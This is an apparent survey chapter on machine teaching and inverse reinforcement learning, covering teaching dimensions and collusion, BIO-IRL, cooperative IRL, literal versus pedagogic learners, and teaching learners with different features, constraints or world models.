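In the class made up of the empty set and m singletons, the first round removes all the singletons, since each needs one example. Only the empty set remains, and it needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1, while the classical one is m. The learner assumes the empty set until it sees a positive example. The three kinds of behavior in the grid work the same way. The lowest and highest price ranges each need one state-action pair, so the first round removes them and the middle range becomes the default. The maximum number of pairs needed for any behavior falls from two to one.

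In *preference-based teaching*, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2017, the learner has a strict preference order over the hypotheses, which may leave some pairs unranked. A set S teaches h if h is consistent with S and the learner prefers h to every other hypothesis consistent with S. The preference-based teaching dimension is the worst-case number of examples needed under the best order for the class. On finite classes, it equals the recursive teaching dimension (Simon, 2025). On infinite classes, preference-based teaching can succeed where recursive teaching fails. For thresholds on the real line, the recursive procedure cannot continue because almost no threshold has a finite teaching set, but a learner that prefers the highest consistent threshold learns a threshold of exactly 0.3 from one positive example at 0.3.

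| Model | What the learner must know besides the class | Four sets in a circle | Empty set and m singletons | All subsets of m points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Nothing | 2 | m | m |
| Recursive | The removal rule | 2 | 1 | m |
| Preference-based | A ranking of the hypotheses | 2 | 1 | m |
| No-clash | The teaching set for each hypothesis | 1 | 1 | m/2, rounded up |

All four models satisfy the Goldman-Mathias condition, and each is at least as powerful as the one above it. No collusion-free model can do better than no-clash teaching, because every such model has to avoid clashes. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) states this result for batch models, in which the teacher gives all the examples at once.

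A recursive teacher and learner can each work out the removal order from the class, without communicating. Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of examples, a computer can check in polynomial time whether that many are enough for recursive teaching. For no-clash teaching, the same question is NP-hard even for a single example. There can also be several equally good no-clash teachers. In the circle, the teacher could just as well show the second member of each set. If the teacher shows the first member and the learner expects the second, the learner gets every set wrong.

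### When a shared preference becomes a code

*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2019) describes all these models in terms of a preference over hypotheses that the teacher and learner share. In the classical model, the learner is indifferent between hypotheses. Fixed rankings give the recursive teaching dimension, and rankings that can change with the version space give the no-clash dimension. A coding trick is also a shared preference in this framework, so a further condition has to separate legitimate preferences from codes.

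There is a good case that a fixed ranking is legitimate. The teacher and learner settle on it before anyone picks a target, so it can't favor every target at once. The examples still have to contradict every hypothesis the learner prefers to the target. If every labeling is possible, no ranking reduces the number of examples needed. With ten points and at most one example per target, a counting argument shows that no ranking can teach more than 11 hypotheses, which is the number of thresholds on 1 to 10.

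The preference-based dimension, however, assumes that the learner has the best possible ranking. Describing an arbitrary ranking of eleven thresholds takes about 25 yes-or-no answers, while naming one threshold takes fewer than four. If the teacher had to convey the ranking first, naming the target directly would take fewer answers. The ranking therefore reduces total communication only if the learner already has it or if the teacher and learner reuse it for many targets. A learner that prefers simple hypotheses, or a Bayesian learner with a prior, has a ranking that wasn't designed for teaching, and a teacher who takes it into account isn't using a code. A ranking resembles a code to the extent that it exists only to make the teacher's job easier.

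No-clash teaching goes further. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with two corridors, and its owner may have forbidden either, both or neither. Normally the owner has to demonstrate one choice for each corridor. The following scheme from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, translated into corridors, needs one choice in total:

- Driving through A means that neither corridor is forbidden.
- Driving through B means that only A is forbidden.
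- Avoiding B means that only B is forbidden.
- Avoiding A means that both are forbidden.

No two of these clash, so the scheme is collusion-free by definition. Pairing up m corridors this way halves the number of demonstrations. But driving through B gives no evidence about A. The robot concludes that A is forbidden only because the owner chose to demonstrate B. If the owner doesn't know the scheme and drives through B in a building with no forbidden corridors, the robot will start avoiding A. A learner can have good reason to draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples. BIO-IRL, Brown and Niekum's algorithm for learners whose teacher is trying to be informative, does this. But the corridor scheme depends on a convention that the robot couldn't have guessed.

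Simon's tournaments are an even clearer case. In a tournament, each of n players plays every other player once, with no draws. Hypothesis j is the set of players who did not beat player j, including j, and the teacher teaches it by showing player j as a positive example. If player i beat player j, then i is not in hypothesis j, so the example for hypothesis i contradicts hypothesis j. Since one of any two players beat the other, no two hypotheses clash, and the no-clash dimension is 1. Yet the j-th example still names the j-th hypothesis, as in the original coding trick. The code satisfies the Goldman-Mathias condition because, in every pair, at least one of the two examples happens to contradict the other hypothesis.

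Recursive teaching can't use such names. Simon proves that for nearly all large tournaments, the recursive teaching dimension grows roughly like log n. With a million players, some tournaments need at least seven examples. Simon also shows that by combining the tournament sets with their complements, a no-clash teacher can teach 2n hypotheses over n points with one example each. This is the maximum for any code that always uses exactly one example, even an unrestricted one, because n points allow only 2n different labeled examples.

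*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) lists stricter proposals that the teaching method should work for any ordering of the hypotheses or examples, or that the teacher and student should have incompatible hypothesis spaces. None has become standard, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that no general definition of collusion exists. The no-clash dimension is best treated as a lower limit on what collusion-free teaching requires, since some of the schemes that achieve it are effectively codes.

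### Teaching and the VC dimension

The classical teaching dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension, so researchers have long hoped that a better model of teaching would bring the two closer.

Recursive teaching comes close but sometimes needs more examples than the VC dimension. As Hu and colleagues recount, Kuhlmann found classes in 1999 where the ratio is 3/2, and in 2016 Chen, Cheng and Tang used SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical constraints, to find classes where it is 5/3. That is still the largest ratio known. Hu and colleagues proved that for a finite class with VC dimension d, the recursive teaching dimension is at most

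39.3752d² − 3.6330d.

The best earlier bound that depended only on d grew exponentially. The new bound has loose constants. For d = 2 it gives about 150, although Chen and colleagues had already proved a limit of 6 and the worst known class needs 3. Hu and colleagues also found that large random classes almost always have a recursive teaching dimension below their VC dimension. It is still unknown whether a fixed multiple of d is always enough.

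The no-clash dimension is never larger than the recursive one, so the quadratic bound applies to it too. Nobody has found a class whose no-clash dimension exceeds its VC dimension. Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked the published classes whose recursive dimension exceeds their VC dimension. The smallest of these, which Manfred Warmuth discovered, has ten hypotheses over five points, a VC dimension of 2, a recursive dimension of 3 and a no-clash dimension of 2.

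In October 2026, *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) still described the general question as open, but settled it for one family of classes. In these classes, each hypothesis consists of one node and its immediate neighbors in a planar network, which is one that can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples per hypothesis are always enough for these classes; the best previous bound was five. Deciding whether one example is enough is NP-complete even for these networks.

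*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, March 2026) offers a proof for all finite classes, but the proof fails. Its construction is a recursive teaching plan that removes hypotheses in rounds, using sets of d examples to identify hypotheses among those that remain, where d is the VC dimension. If this always worked, the recursive teaching dimension could never exceed the VC dimension, but it does in the classes with ratios of 3/2 and 5/3. On Warmuth's class, where d = 2, the construction fails in the first round. That round needs a pair of labeled examples that fits exactly one of the ten hypotheses, but every pair that fits one of them also fits another, so the round removes nothing. The conjecture may still be true, and it holds for Warmuth's class, but a proof will have to use teaching sets that no ranking of the hypotheses can produce.

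There has been more progress on the related problem of sample compression. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) gives a proof, found autonomously by an AI system, that about d² log² d examples from any labeled dataset, plus a few extra bits, are enough to reconstruct all its labels. Compression resembles teaching, but it has no rule against collusion. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that for the class of all subsets of five points, two examples suffice for compression, while collusion-free teaching needs three.

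### Networks that invented their own codes

Coding tricks also arise without anyone planning them. Milli and colleagues trained two neural networks, a teacher that picked or generated examples and a student that guessed the target from them. The usual method was to train both together to reduce the student's error. This objective doesn't require the examples to resemble the target, so the networks can end up using any code that works. Milli and colleagues give the example of a teacher that could convey "dog" with a picture of a giraffe.

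In one task, the target was a rectangle, and the teacher could show two points anywhere in the plane. When the teacher and student networks were trained jointly, the student learned to infer the rectangle, but the points had no clear relation to it. Milli and colleagues then trained the networks separately. They first trained the student on ten random points inside each rectangle, then froze it and trained a teacher to pick two points for it. This teacher showed points close to opposite corners, as people tend to do. It was not required to stay inside the rectangle, but the student had been trained on points from there.

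The method gave similarly intuitive results in three other tasks:

- To teach the locations of two clusters of numbers, the teacher showed one number near the center of each. Two random examples come from the same cluster half the time.
- To teach a category such as "red circles", it picked two images that shared only the relevant properties, for example two red circles with different sizes and borders.
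- To teach a category in a hierarchy, such as a group of animals, it picked two images whose closest common category was the target.

Milli and colleagues also tested the examples on people and concluded that the separately trained teacher's choices were effective for human learners too.

Keeping the student fixed seems to have been essential. When Milli and colleagues trained the student on random examples first and then trained both networks together, the examples were no easier to interpret than those from joint training alone, because the student could still adopt a code during joint training. Further rounds of separate training didn't improve the examples either.

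The corner strategy satisfies the Goldman-Mathias condition if the student guesses the smallest rectangle that contains the points. Two opposite corners then identify the target, and further points inside it do not change the guess. This is preference-based teaching in which the student prefers small rectangles. The student in the experiment learned its expectations from random examples before there was a teacher, so the teacher had to adapt to them and could not agree on a code with the student.

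## Learners that assume the demonstrations were chosen to teach

The student networks in the last experiment did not assume that a teacher had chosen their examples. A learner that does assume this can also draw conclusions from the choice. In the six-cell grid, suppose the learner is told that each white cell costs 1 and the shaded cell costs between 0.5 and 10. The teacher starts at the bottom middle and goes around the shaded cell, which rules out costs below 1 but fits every cost above. The learner can infer that a good teacher with a cost above 2.539 would have started at the top right, where one detour teaches everything. With a cost between 1 and 2.539, the teacher needs two trajectories anyway and the bottom middle is a sensible place to start, so the lower range is more likely.

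### The information gap

Brown and Niekum built this reasoning into Bayesian IRL. Their algorithm, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), searches for a reward under which the demonstrations are both optimal and well chosen. It multiplies the usual likelihood by a second factor:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · infoGap(D, R)) · Π P(a | s, R),

where the product runs over the state-action pairs in D. The parameter λ expresses how confident the learner is that the teacher is trying to be informative. With λ = 0, the algorithm is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

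To compute the information gap for a candidate reward R, the learner finds R's optimal policy and the half-spaces that define its behavioral equivalence class. It runs SCOT to find how a teacher with reward R would have taught, and keeps only as many of SCOT's trajectories as D contains. It then scores D and the SCOT trajectories on how closely their half-spaces match those of the class. A pair of half-spaces scores 1 if they coincide, 0 if they face opposite directions, and an intermediate value that depends on the angle between them otherwise. Each set's score is the average over the class's half-spaces, and the gap is the absolute difference between the two scores.

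In the grid, the trajectory from the bottom middle implies w_white ≤ 0 and w_shaded ≤ w_white. For a cost above 2.539, w_white ≤ 0 matches the class exactly, but w_shaded ≤ w_white is 23.5 degrees away from w_shaded ≤ 2.539·w_white, so the demonstration scores 0.935. SCOT's trajectory from the top right scores 1, so the gap is 0.065. For a cost between 1 and 2.539, several trajectories tie for first place in SCOT's set. If SCOT breaks the tie in favor of the bottom middle, the gap is zero. With λ = 100, the extra factor then favors the lower range by about 680 to 1. If all costs were equally likely beforehand, ordinary Bayesian IRL would give the lower range a probability of only 17% after this demonstration, because the range is narrow, while BIO-IRL would give it 99%.

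Brown and Niekum's example is a chain of orange, white and black states with two actions in each. Several policies fit the one demonstrated trajectory, and ordinary Bayesian IRL assigns them all the same likelihood. BIO-IRL favors the policy for which orange and black are equally good and both better than white. If the teacher had preferred black to everything else, an informative demonstration would have started in the leftmost state and moved right to the end of the chain.

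They also tested the algorithm on a simulated ball-sorting task. A ball starts somewhere on a 6-by-6 grid of table positions, and the teacher moves it into one of four bins at the corners. The reward has five features, one for each bin and one for the table. For each of 50 random rewards, SCOT chose ten-step trajectories, which BIO-IRL and ordinary Bayesian IRL received one at a time. BIO-IRL, with λ = 100, needed fewer trajectories to reach the same performance. This is the most favorable test possible for BIO-IRL, since it assumes the teacher uses SCOT. Brown and Niekum did not try BIO-IRL on demonstrations from people.

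### When another true demonstration misleads the learner

The Goldman-Mathias condition requires that further true examples never change a correct conclusion, and BIO-IRL violates it. Suppose the shaded cell really costs 2, so the learner was right to favor the lower range. The teacher then adds a trajectory that goes straight up from the bottom left to the exit. This trajectory is optimal whatever the cell costs and adds no new half-space, but the learner now compares two demonstrations with SCOT's best two. For the lower range, two well-chosen trajectories would have taught the whole class, so the gap rises from 0 to 0.060. For the upper range, one trajectory was already enough, so the gap stays at 0.065.

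The factor of 680 shrinks to about 1.7, and the probability of the lower range falls from 99% to 26%. The learner's expected cost rises from 1.8 to 5.1. At the top right, a learner that acts on this expected cost switches from the correct route through the shaded cell to the detour. A learner that acts on the most likely cost would narrowly keep the correct route, but it would also switch if the discount factor were 0.8.

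A new demonstration that is equally likely under the true reward and a rival changes the log-odds between them by λ times the difference in how much their gaps change. If the true reward's gap grows enough more than the rival's, the learner switches from the true reward to the rival. This can happen only while the demonstrations fit more than one behavior. Once they include a complete teaching set for the true reward, its gap stays at zero (provided the algorithm discards redundant half-spaces), and, apart from ties, only rewards that lead to the same behavior still fit. BIO-IRL is therefore vulnerable to this error in exactly the situations where it can outperform an ordinary learner.

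BIO-IRL goes wrong here because it assumes the teacher made good use of however many demonstrations it gave, not because the teacher chose badly. As in the corrected start-state scheme, the two teaching sets do not clash, so a collusion-free learner could keep the lower range as its default until it saw the detour, however many uninformative trajectories came first.

Real teachers often repeat themselves. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, simulated teachers who choose pairs of trajectories for a learner to compare. With a teacher who knew exactly what it believed, the learner needed about half as many rounds as when it chose its own questions. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, they lost part of this advantage by spending rounds on things the learner already knew. Their learner took each comparison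 at face value, so the repetition only wasted rounds. A learner like BIO-IRL could also have drawn false conclusions from it.

### Teaching as a cooperative game

BIO-IRL's teacher still demonstrates only optimal behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) dropped this restriction. It defines a game, CIRL, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. Both know the distribution that θ comes from. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning θ, and the human may benefit from teaching θ to the robot even if doing so reduces their immediate reward.

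In their example, the human and the robot each move once. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, but a robot that expects expert behavior concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. In general, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92,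 or about 0.446 and 0.554. The best demonstration for this robot is therefore not always the expert's best behavior. Averaged over all values of θ, though, the improvement is only about 0.4%.

The benefit can be larger in tasks with more to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode, after which the robot continues alone from a random position. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL. The expert human went to the area of highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive human picked the trajectory τ that maximized

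θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the trajectory's feature total, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much teaching matters relative to reward. In one of their examples, this human visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 random rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, instructive demonstrations led to clearly lower losses and more accurate rewards. The robot did best when it expected the human to be moderately noisy. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing, while for a robot that expects perfection, many rewards predict the same trajectory.

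In both the example and the experiment, the human adapts to a robot that takes the demonstrations literally. A robot can do better still if it assumes the human is teaching. In the simulated cooking task of *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the human and robot made the right recipe 97% of the time when each reasoned about the other, compared with 46% under standard IRL.

The optimal pair of strategies in CIRL is the best plan the human and robot could agree on before the human observes θ. If the human has irrelevant actions that sacrifice little reward, that plan can use them as an arbitrary code for the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both sides this way is infeasible with real people.

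### When the person is not teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to take a teacher's demonstrations literally or to treat ordinary behavior as teaching. In their example, a learner knows that walking on pavement is allowed but not whether walking on grass is. If both are allowed, a person who is just walking to a goal uses either equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. If the learner starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement, it concludes that grass is off limits with probability two thirds if it reads the choice literally, and with certainty if it assumes the person is teaching. The literal learner is right but underconfident if the person was teaching, whereas the teaching-aware learner may be certain and wrong if the person was just walking.

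Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any game where both sides share a payoff U:

U(teaching, aware) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, aware).

The proof has three steps. The aware learner's response to a teaching person is the best one by definition. With a literal learner, teaching works at least as well as behaving normally, since otherwise the person would not teach. The literal learner's response to ordinary behavior is the best one. The result ranks the two mistakes, but which learner is better overall depends on how many people teach and on how much the learners' performance differs with each kind of person.

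They then gave both kinds of learner demonstrations from 60 people in an experiment from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). The people crossed a grid with three colors of tile. Each color was either safe or lost them 2 points, so the learner had to pick one of eight possible rewards. Some participants just did the task, while others knew that a learner would watch them. As the theorem predicts, the aware learner with ordinary demonstrations did significantly worse than the literal learner with teaching demonstrations. But the aware learner also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal one when people were trying to teach. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the aware learner did better.

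One reason is that people told to teach do not always do so. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the aware learner's accuracy dropped to 90%, and the literal learner's hardly changed. But the aware learner would still have beaten the literal one at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

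A model that mixed teaching with ordinary behavior predicted people's actions much better, but giving it to the aware learner did not improve the learner's inferences. Milli and Dragan constructed an example to show how this can happen. One model makes the observed actions four times as likely as another does but gives the true goals a lower combined probability, 0.125 against 0.148. (The paper prints an extra factor of two thirds in the second figure, which would reverse the comparison.) The example depends on a wrong prior, which treats both goals as equally likely although one occurs twice as often as the other in the data. With the correct prior, the model that predicts actions better also gives better inferences.

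Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about improving the model. They prove that a very small error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong, but their proof relies on a constructed person whose oddities fall exactly on the observed actions. If the probabilities of actions vary smoothly enough with the reward (the technical condition is strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model. Literal learning can also fail, and *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating every person as noisily rational seriously harms reward inference when the person is, for example, short-sighted. Milli and Dragan's theorem supports the literal assumption only in comparison with the assumption of teaching.

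### A reply from 2026

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal learner can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have one block each left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot's prior probability for A is b. If the person places a block at the side, a literal robot raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b), because someone building B would do the same half the time. When b is below one third, the result is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side. Either way they build B, even if the person wants A.

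A teaching-aware robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top, which leaves no doubt about the goal. It therefore takes a block at the side as a signal for A, whatever its prior. But a person who wants B and isn't teaching places the first block at the side half the time, and then gets A. If 20% of people want A and the robot knows this, the pair builds the right shape this often:

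| Robot | Person teaches | Person does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching-aware | 100% | 60% |
| Literal | 80% | 80% |

The figures are consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the aware robot does better on average if more than half of people teach. If 70% do, as in their data, it succeeds 88% of the time. People who want A also have a reason to prefer the aware robot, since they never succeed with the literal one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test their robot with people, and a person would have to realize that the position of one block is a signal.

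A learner could also try to work out whether the person is teaching, and adjust. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) found that language models did this only partly in a related test that used instructions instead of demonstrations. One speaker left out details that the listener could infer from context, while another meant only what the words literally said. When feedback suggested that reading more into the literal speaker's words was probably a mistake, Claude still did so in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%.

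## Teaching a learner whose features, constraints or world model differ

So far, we have assumed that the learner has the same features as the teacher, can copy anything it sees, and knows how the environment works. If any of these assumptions fails, the teacher's own best behavior can be a poor demonstration, however often the teacher repeats it. All the remedies rely on the teacher's beliefs about the learner, which can be wrong.

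### Features the learner cannot see

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe the learner's view of the world with a matrix A. The teacher sees the features φ(s), but the learner sees only Aφ(s). The matrix may drop features, as when a car has no sensor for something its driver watches, or merge several into one.

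If the feature counts of two policies differ by a vector v with Av = 0, the learner can't tell the policies apart, even if one is much worse. With w\* scaled to length 1, the *teaching risk* is the largest change in value that a difference of length 1 can hide:

ρ(A; w\*) = max w\*·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The risk is 0 if the learner's features can express the true reward exactly, and 1 if they capture none of it. It depends only on the learner's features and the true weights, so the teacher can compute it before giving any demonstration. Zhu and colleagues used the same term for a different quantity, the distance between a trained learner and its target.

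In the six-cell grid, the true weights are −1 for a white cell and −4 for a shaded one, and the teacher takes the detour from the top right. Suppose the learner has a single feature and exactly matches the teacher's count of it.

| The learner's only feature | Teaching risk | Worst behavior that matches the teacher | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded cells | 0.24 | Wander among the white cells forever | 5.9 |
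| Cells of either color | 0.51 | Spend three steps in the shaded cell, then exit | 7.3 |
| White cells | 0.97 | Never exit, and spend most of the time in the shaded cell | 23.6 |

Haug and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect matching. If the learner's feature counts are within ε of the teacher's, as the learner sees them, then

loss < ε/σ + ρ·D,

where D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A changes the length of a vector perpendicular to the hidden directions. To derive the bound, split the difference between the two sets of feature counts into a hidden part and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has a length below ε/σ, and since w\* has length 1, it can't change the value by more than that. The hidden part has a length of at most D, so by the definition of the risk it changes the value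 by at most ρ·D. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they leave ρ·D as it is.

In the paper's example, an agent moves left or right at every step along a corridor of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The teacher goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell, where the reward is zero, so the teaching risk is 1. A learner that goes left and alternates between the first two cells matches the teacher perfectly on this feature. From the middle cell, with a discount factor of 0.9, the teacher's policy is worth 6.6 and this mirror image −6.6. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, its policy is worth only 2.4, but the worst case, again the mirror image, improves to −2.4.

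### Choosing which features to add

Different demonstrations can limit the damage in the corridor, but the teacher can remove it only by changing which features the learner observes. Haug and colleagues' algorithm, TRGREEDY, does this in rounds. In each round, the teacher picks from a fixed list the feature that most lowers the teaching risk, and the learner adds it to its matrix as a new row. The learner then trains a policy to match the teacher's feature counts. The new feature could be an extra sensor for a robot or advice to a person to watch out for something. The list has to be limited because a teacher who could add any feature would add w\*·φ(s), which is the reward itself.

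In the corridor, a sensor for the rightmost cell solves the problem, even though it lowers the risk only from 1 to 0.77. The teacher's policy visits that cell as often as possible, so the learner can match the visit count only by copying the policy. The risk does not depend on which policies the environment allows, so the bound can be much too pessimistic.

Another of the paper's results is that whenever the risk is above zero, the teacher's policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The same case is an exception, because the learner can express a reward of 1 for the rightmost cell and 0 elsewhere, which makes the teacher's policy optimal. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, this set has corners, and a policy at a corner can be optimal for many different rewards.

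Haug and colleagues tested the risk on 20-by-20 grids divided into 100 blocks, each with its own feature and a random reward. They gave learners random matrices with 1 to 100 rows. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but was often high even at fairly large risk, especially with little discounting. This is because a learner that discounts little only has to know about some good block, however far away, rather than find one nearby.

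They then compared three ways of choosing features from a list of 70. TRGREEDY did significantly better than random choice and slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature and picked the best. That method was much slower and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. On smaller grids with a few very good and very bad blocks, TRGREEDY usually chose one of those blocks first.

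TRGREEDY's teacher needs to know the true weights and which differences the learner can't see. A mistake about what the learner can't see may be hard to notice. Suppose the teacher in the six-cell grid thinks the learner sees only white cells, when it actually sees only shaded ones. The teacher adds a feature for shaded cells and calculates that the risk is now zero. But the learner could already see shaded cells, so the new feature changes nothing, and the learner may still wander among the white cells forever while matching every count it can see.

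### Behavior the learner will not copy

A learner with the right features may still be unwilling or unable to do what the teacher does. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a vegetarian who watches someone cook a roast chicken, and of an autopilot that prefers highways for safety but sees demonstrations of the most fuel-efficient route.

Their learner with *hard* constraints looks for the policy π that solves

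minimize ‖μ(π) − μ(teacher)‖ subject to g(μ_c(π)) ≤ 0 for every constraint g,

where μ_c counts the features that the learner's own preferences concern. If the learner can match the demonstrations within its constraints, it does. Otherwise it settles for the nearest feature counts it can reach.

A learner that matches the teacher's feature counts as closely as its constraints allow may still earn far less reward than it could. In the paper's example, stars are worth 1 and pluses 0.9, and both reappear as soon as the agent collects them. The best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. However, the stars are near green cells, and the learner accepts being close to a green cell at most 10% of the time. If we ignore walking time and describe a policy by the shares of time it spends on stars and on pluses, the teacher demonstrates (1, 0). The closest policy the learner accepts is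 (0.1, 0), which is worth 0.1. It collects no pluses in the remaining time because that would take it further from the demonstration. The best policy it could accept is (0.1, 0.9), which is worth 0.91.

The learner-aware teacher therefore finds the policy with the highest true value among those the learner would accept, and demonstrates it. This is a constrained MDP, which the teacher can solve as a linear program if the constraints are linear. The learner can then match the demonstration exactly. In this example, knowing the constraints raises the true value of the learner's policy by 0.81. The gain cannot be negative, because the learner also accepts the policy it would have followed without help.

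The aware teacher teaches good behavior but a misleading reward. Anyone who took the demonstration of (0.1, 0.9) at face value would conclude that pluses are better than stars, and the learner would keep collecting pluses even after the green cells were gone.

With *soft* constraints, the learner weighs its preferences against imitation. It maximizes

H(π) − C_r·(mismatch with the demonstrations) − C_c·(violation of its preferences),

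where H(π) is the policy's entropy, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Leaving entropy aside, the learner in the example copies the teacher's star collecting if C_r is larger than C_c, and refuses if it is smaller. The teacher now faces two nested problems. The inner one predicts which policy the learner will adopt after a given set of demonstrations, and the outer one searches for the demonstrations that lead to the best policy. Tschiatschek and colleagues replace the inner problem with the mathematical conditions that its solution must satisfy. The resulting single problem can have several local optima, so they start the search from two points and keep the better result.

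They tested this on ten random 10-by-10 grids that also contained dots worth 0.2. Yellow cells lay near the pluses, as green cells did near the stars. With C_r = 5 and C_c = 10, learners earned these average rewards:

| What the learner avoids | Teacher ignores preferences | Learner-aware teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Being within one cell of green | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Being within two cells of green, or on yellow | 0.01 | 4.86 |
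| The same, and being next to yellow | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| The same, and being two cells from yellow | 0.00 | 1.30 |

Even the mildest preference made ordinary optimal demonstrations almost useless. When the learner weighted imitation ten times as heavily as its preferences, the two teachers did about equally well, with rewards above 8 for every learner. The teacher therefore has to know both what the learner's preferences are and how strong they are.

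In the star example, overlooking a constraint does more harm than imagining one. If the teacher doesn't know that the learner avoids green, the learner gets 0.1 instead of 0.91. If the teacher wrongly believes that it does, the learner gets 0.91 instead of 1. Tschiatschek and colleagues write that a teacher who doesn't know the constraints and gets no feedback can generally do no better than ignore them. But a teacher with some idea of how likely they are can do better. In the star example, demonstrating (0.1, 0.9) is the better choice whenever the chance that the learner avoids green is above 10%. Too much caution also does harm. In Tschiatschek and colleagues' tests, a teacher who assumed the longest list of preferences did clearly worse than teachers who found out about the constraints during teaching.

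### One class, several world models

Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, ask when one set of demonstrations can teach several learners whose transition probabilities or discount factors differ. Each learner uses its own model to look for state values under which every demonstrated action leads to better states than the alternatives do, by at least some margin. Unlike the half-space constraints used earlier, this rule doesn't require the learner to know how the teacher would act afterward.

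Their example has five states. From state 1, action *a* leads to state 2 and action *b* to state 3. From state 2, *a* leads to state 4 and *b* to state 5. An agent that reaches state 3, 4 or 5 stays there and collects 1, 0 or 2 per step. For learner A, every action works. For learner B, action *a* in state 1 works with probability p and otherwise leaves it where it is. Repeating *a* until it works is then worth

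2γ²p / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))),

while *b* is worth γ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9, the values in state 1 are:

| Learner | Action *a* | Action *b* | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.2 | 9 | *a* |
| B, p = 0.5 | 14.7 | 9 | *a* |
| B, p = 0.05 | 5.6 | 9 | *b* |

Learner B should choose *a* if p is above (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.11 here. (The paper gives a formula that yields 0.14, because it leaves out one step of discounting for action *b*.)

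If p is 0.5, the teacher can teach both learners with two state-action pairs, *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2. If p is 0.05, no single set of demonstrations works for both. Showing *a* in state 1 misleads B, which loses 3.4, and showing *b* there misleads A, which loses 7.2. If the teacher leaves out state 1, both learners consider the two actions equally good and may choose either.

Lopes and Melo conclude that a teacher can teach two learners together if and only if the same policy is optimal for both under the true reward. In that case, showing the best action in every state always works, but a smaller set of demonstrations that works for one learner may fail for the other. If the optimal policies differ, the teacher has to split the class. Their algorithm computes each learner's optimal policy, shows everyone the demonstrations that fit all the policies, and gives the rest individually.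 With p at 0.05, the whole class sees *b* in state 2, and each learner separately sees its own optimal action in state 1. This takes three state-action pairs, compared with four if the learners were taught separately.

Splitting the class saved effort in some tests but not others. In random MDPs, it reduced the effort from 1.67 demonstrated pairs per state to 1.17. In a model of teaching people to brush their teeth, one of whom couldn't hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time, it reduced the effort only from 0.9 to 0.8. It saved nothing in a model of addition with carrying. Giving the whole class the demonstrations designed for one learner took less effort in every test but lost between 1% and 50% of the achievable value on average.

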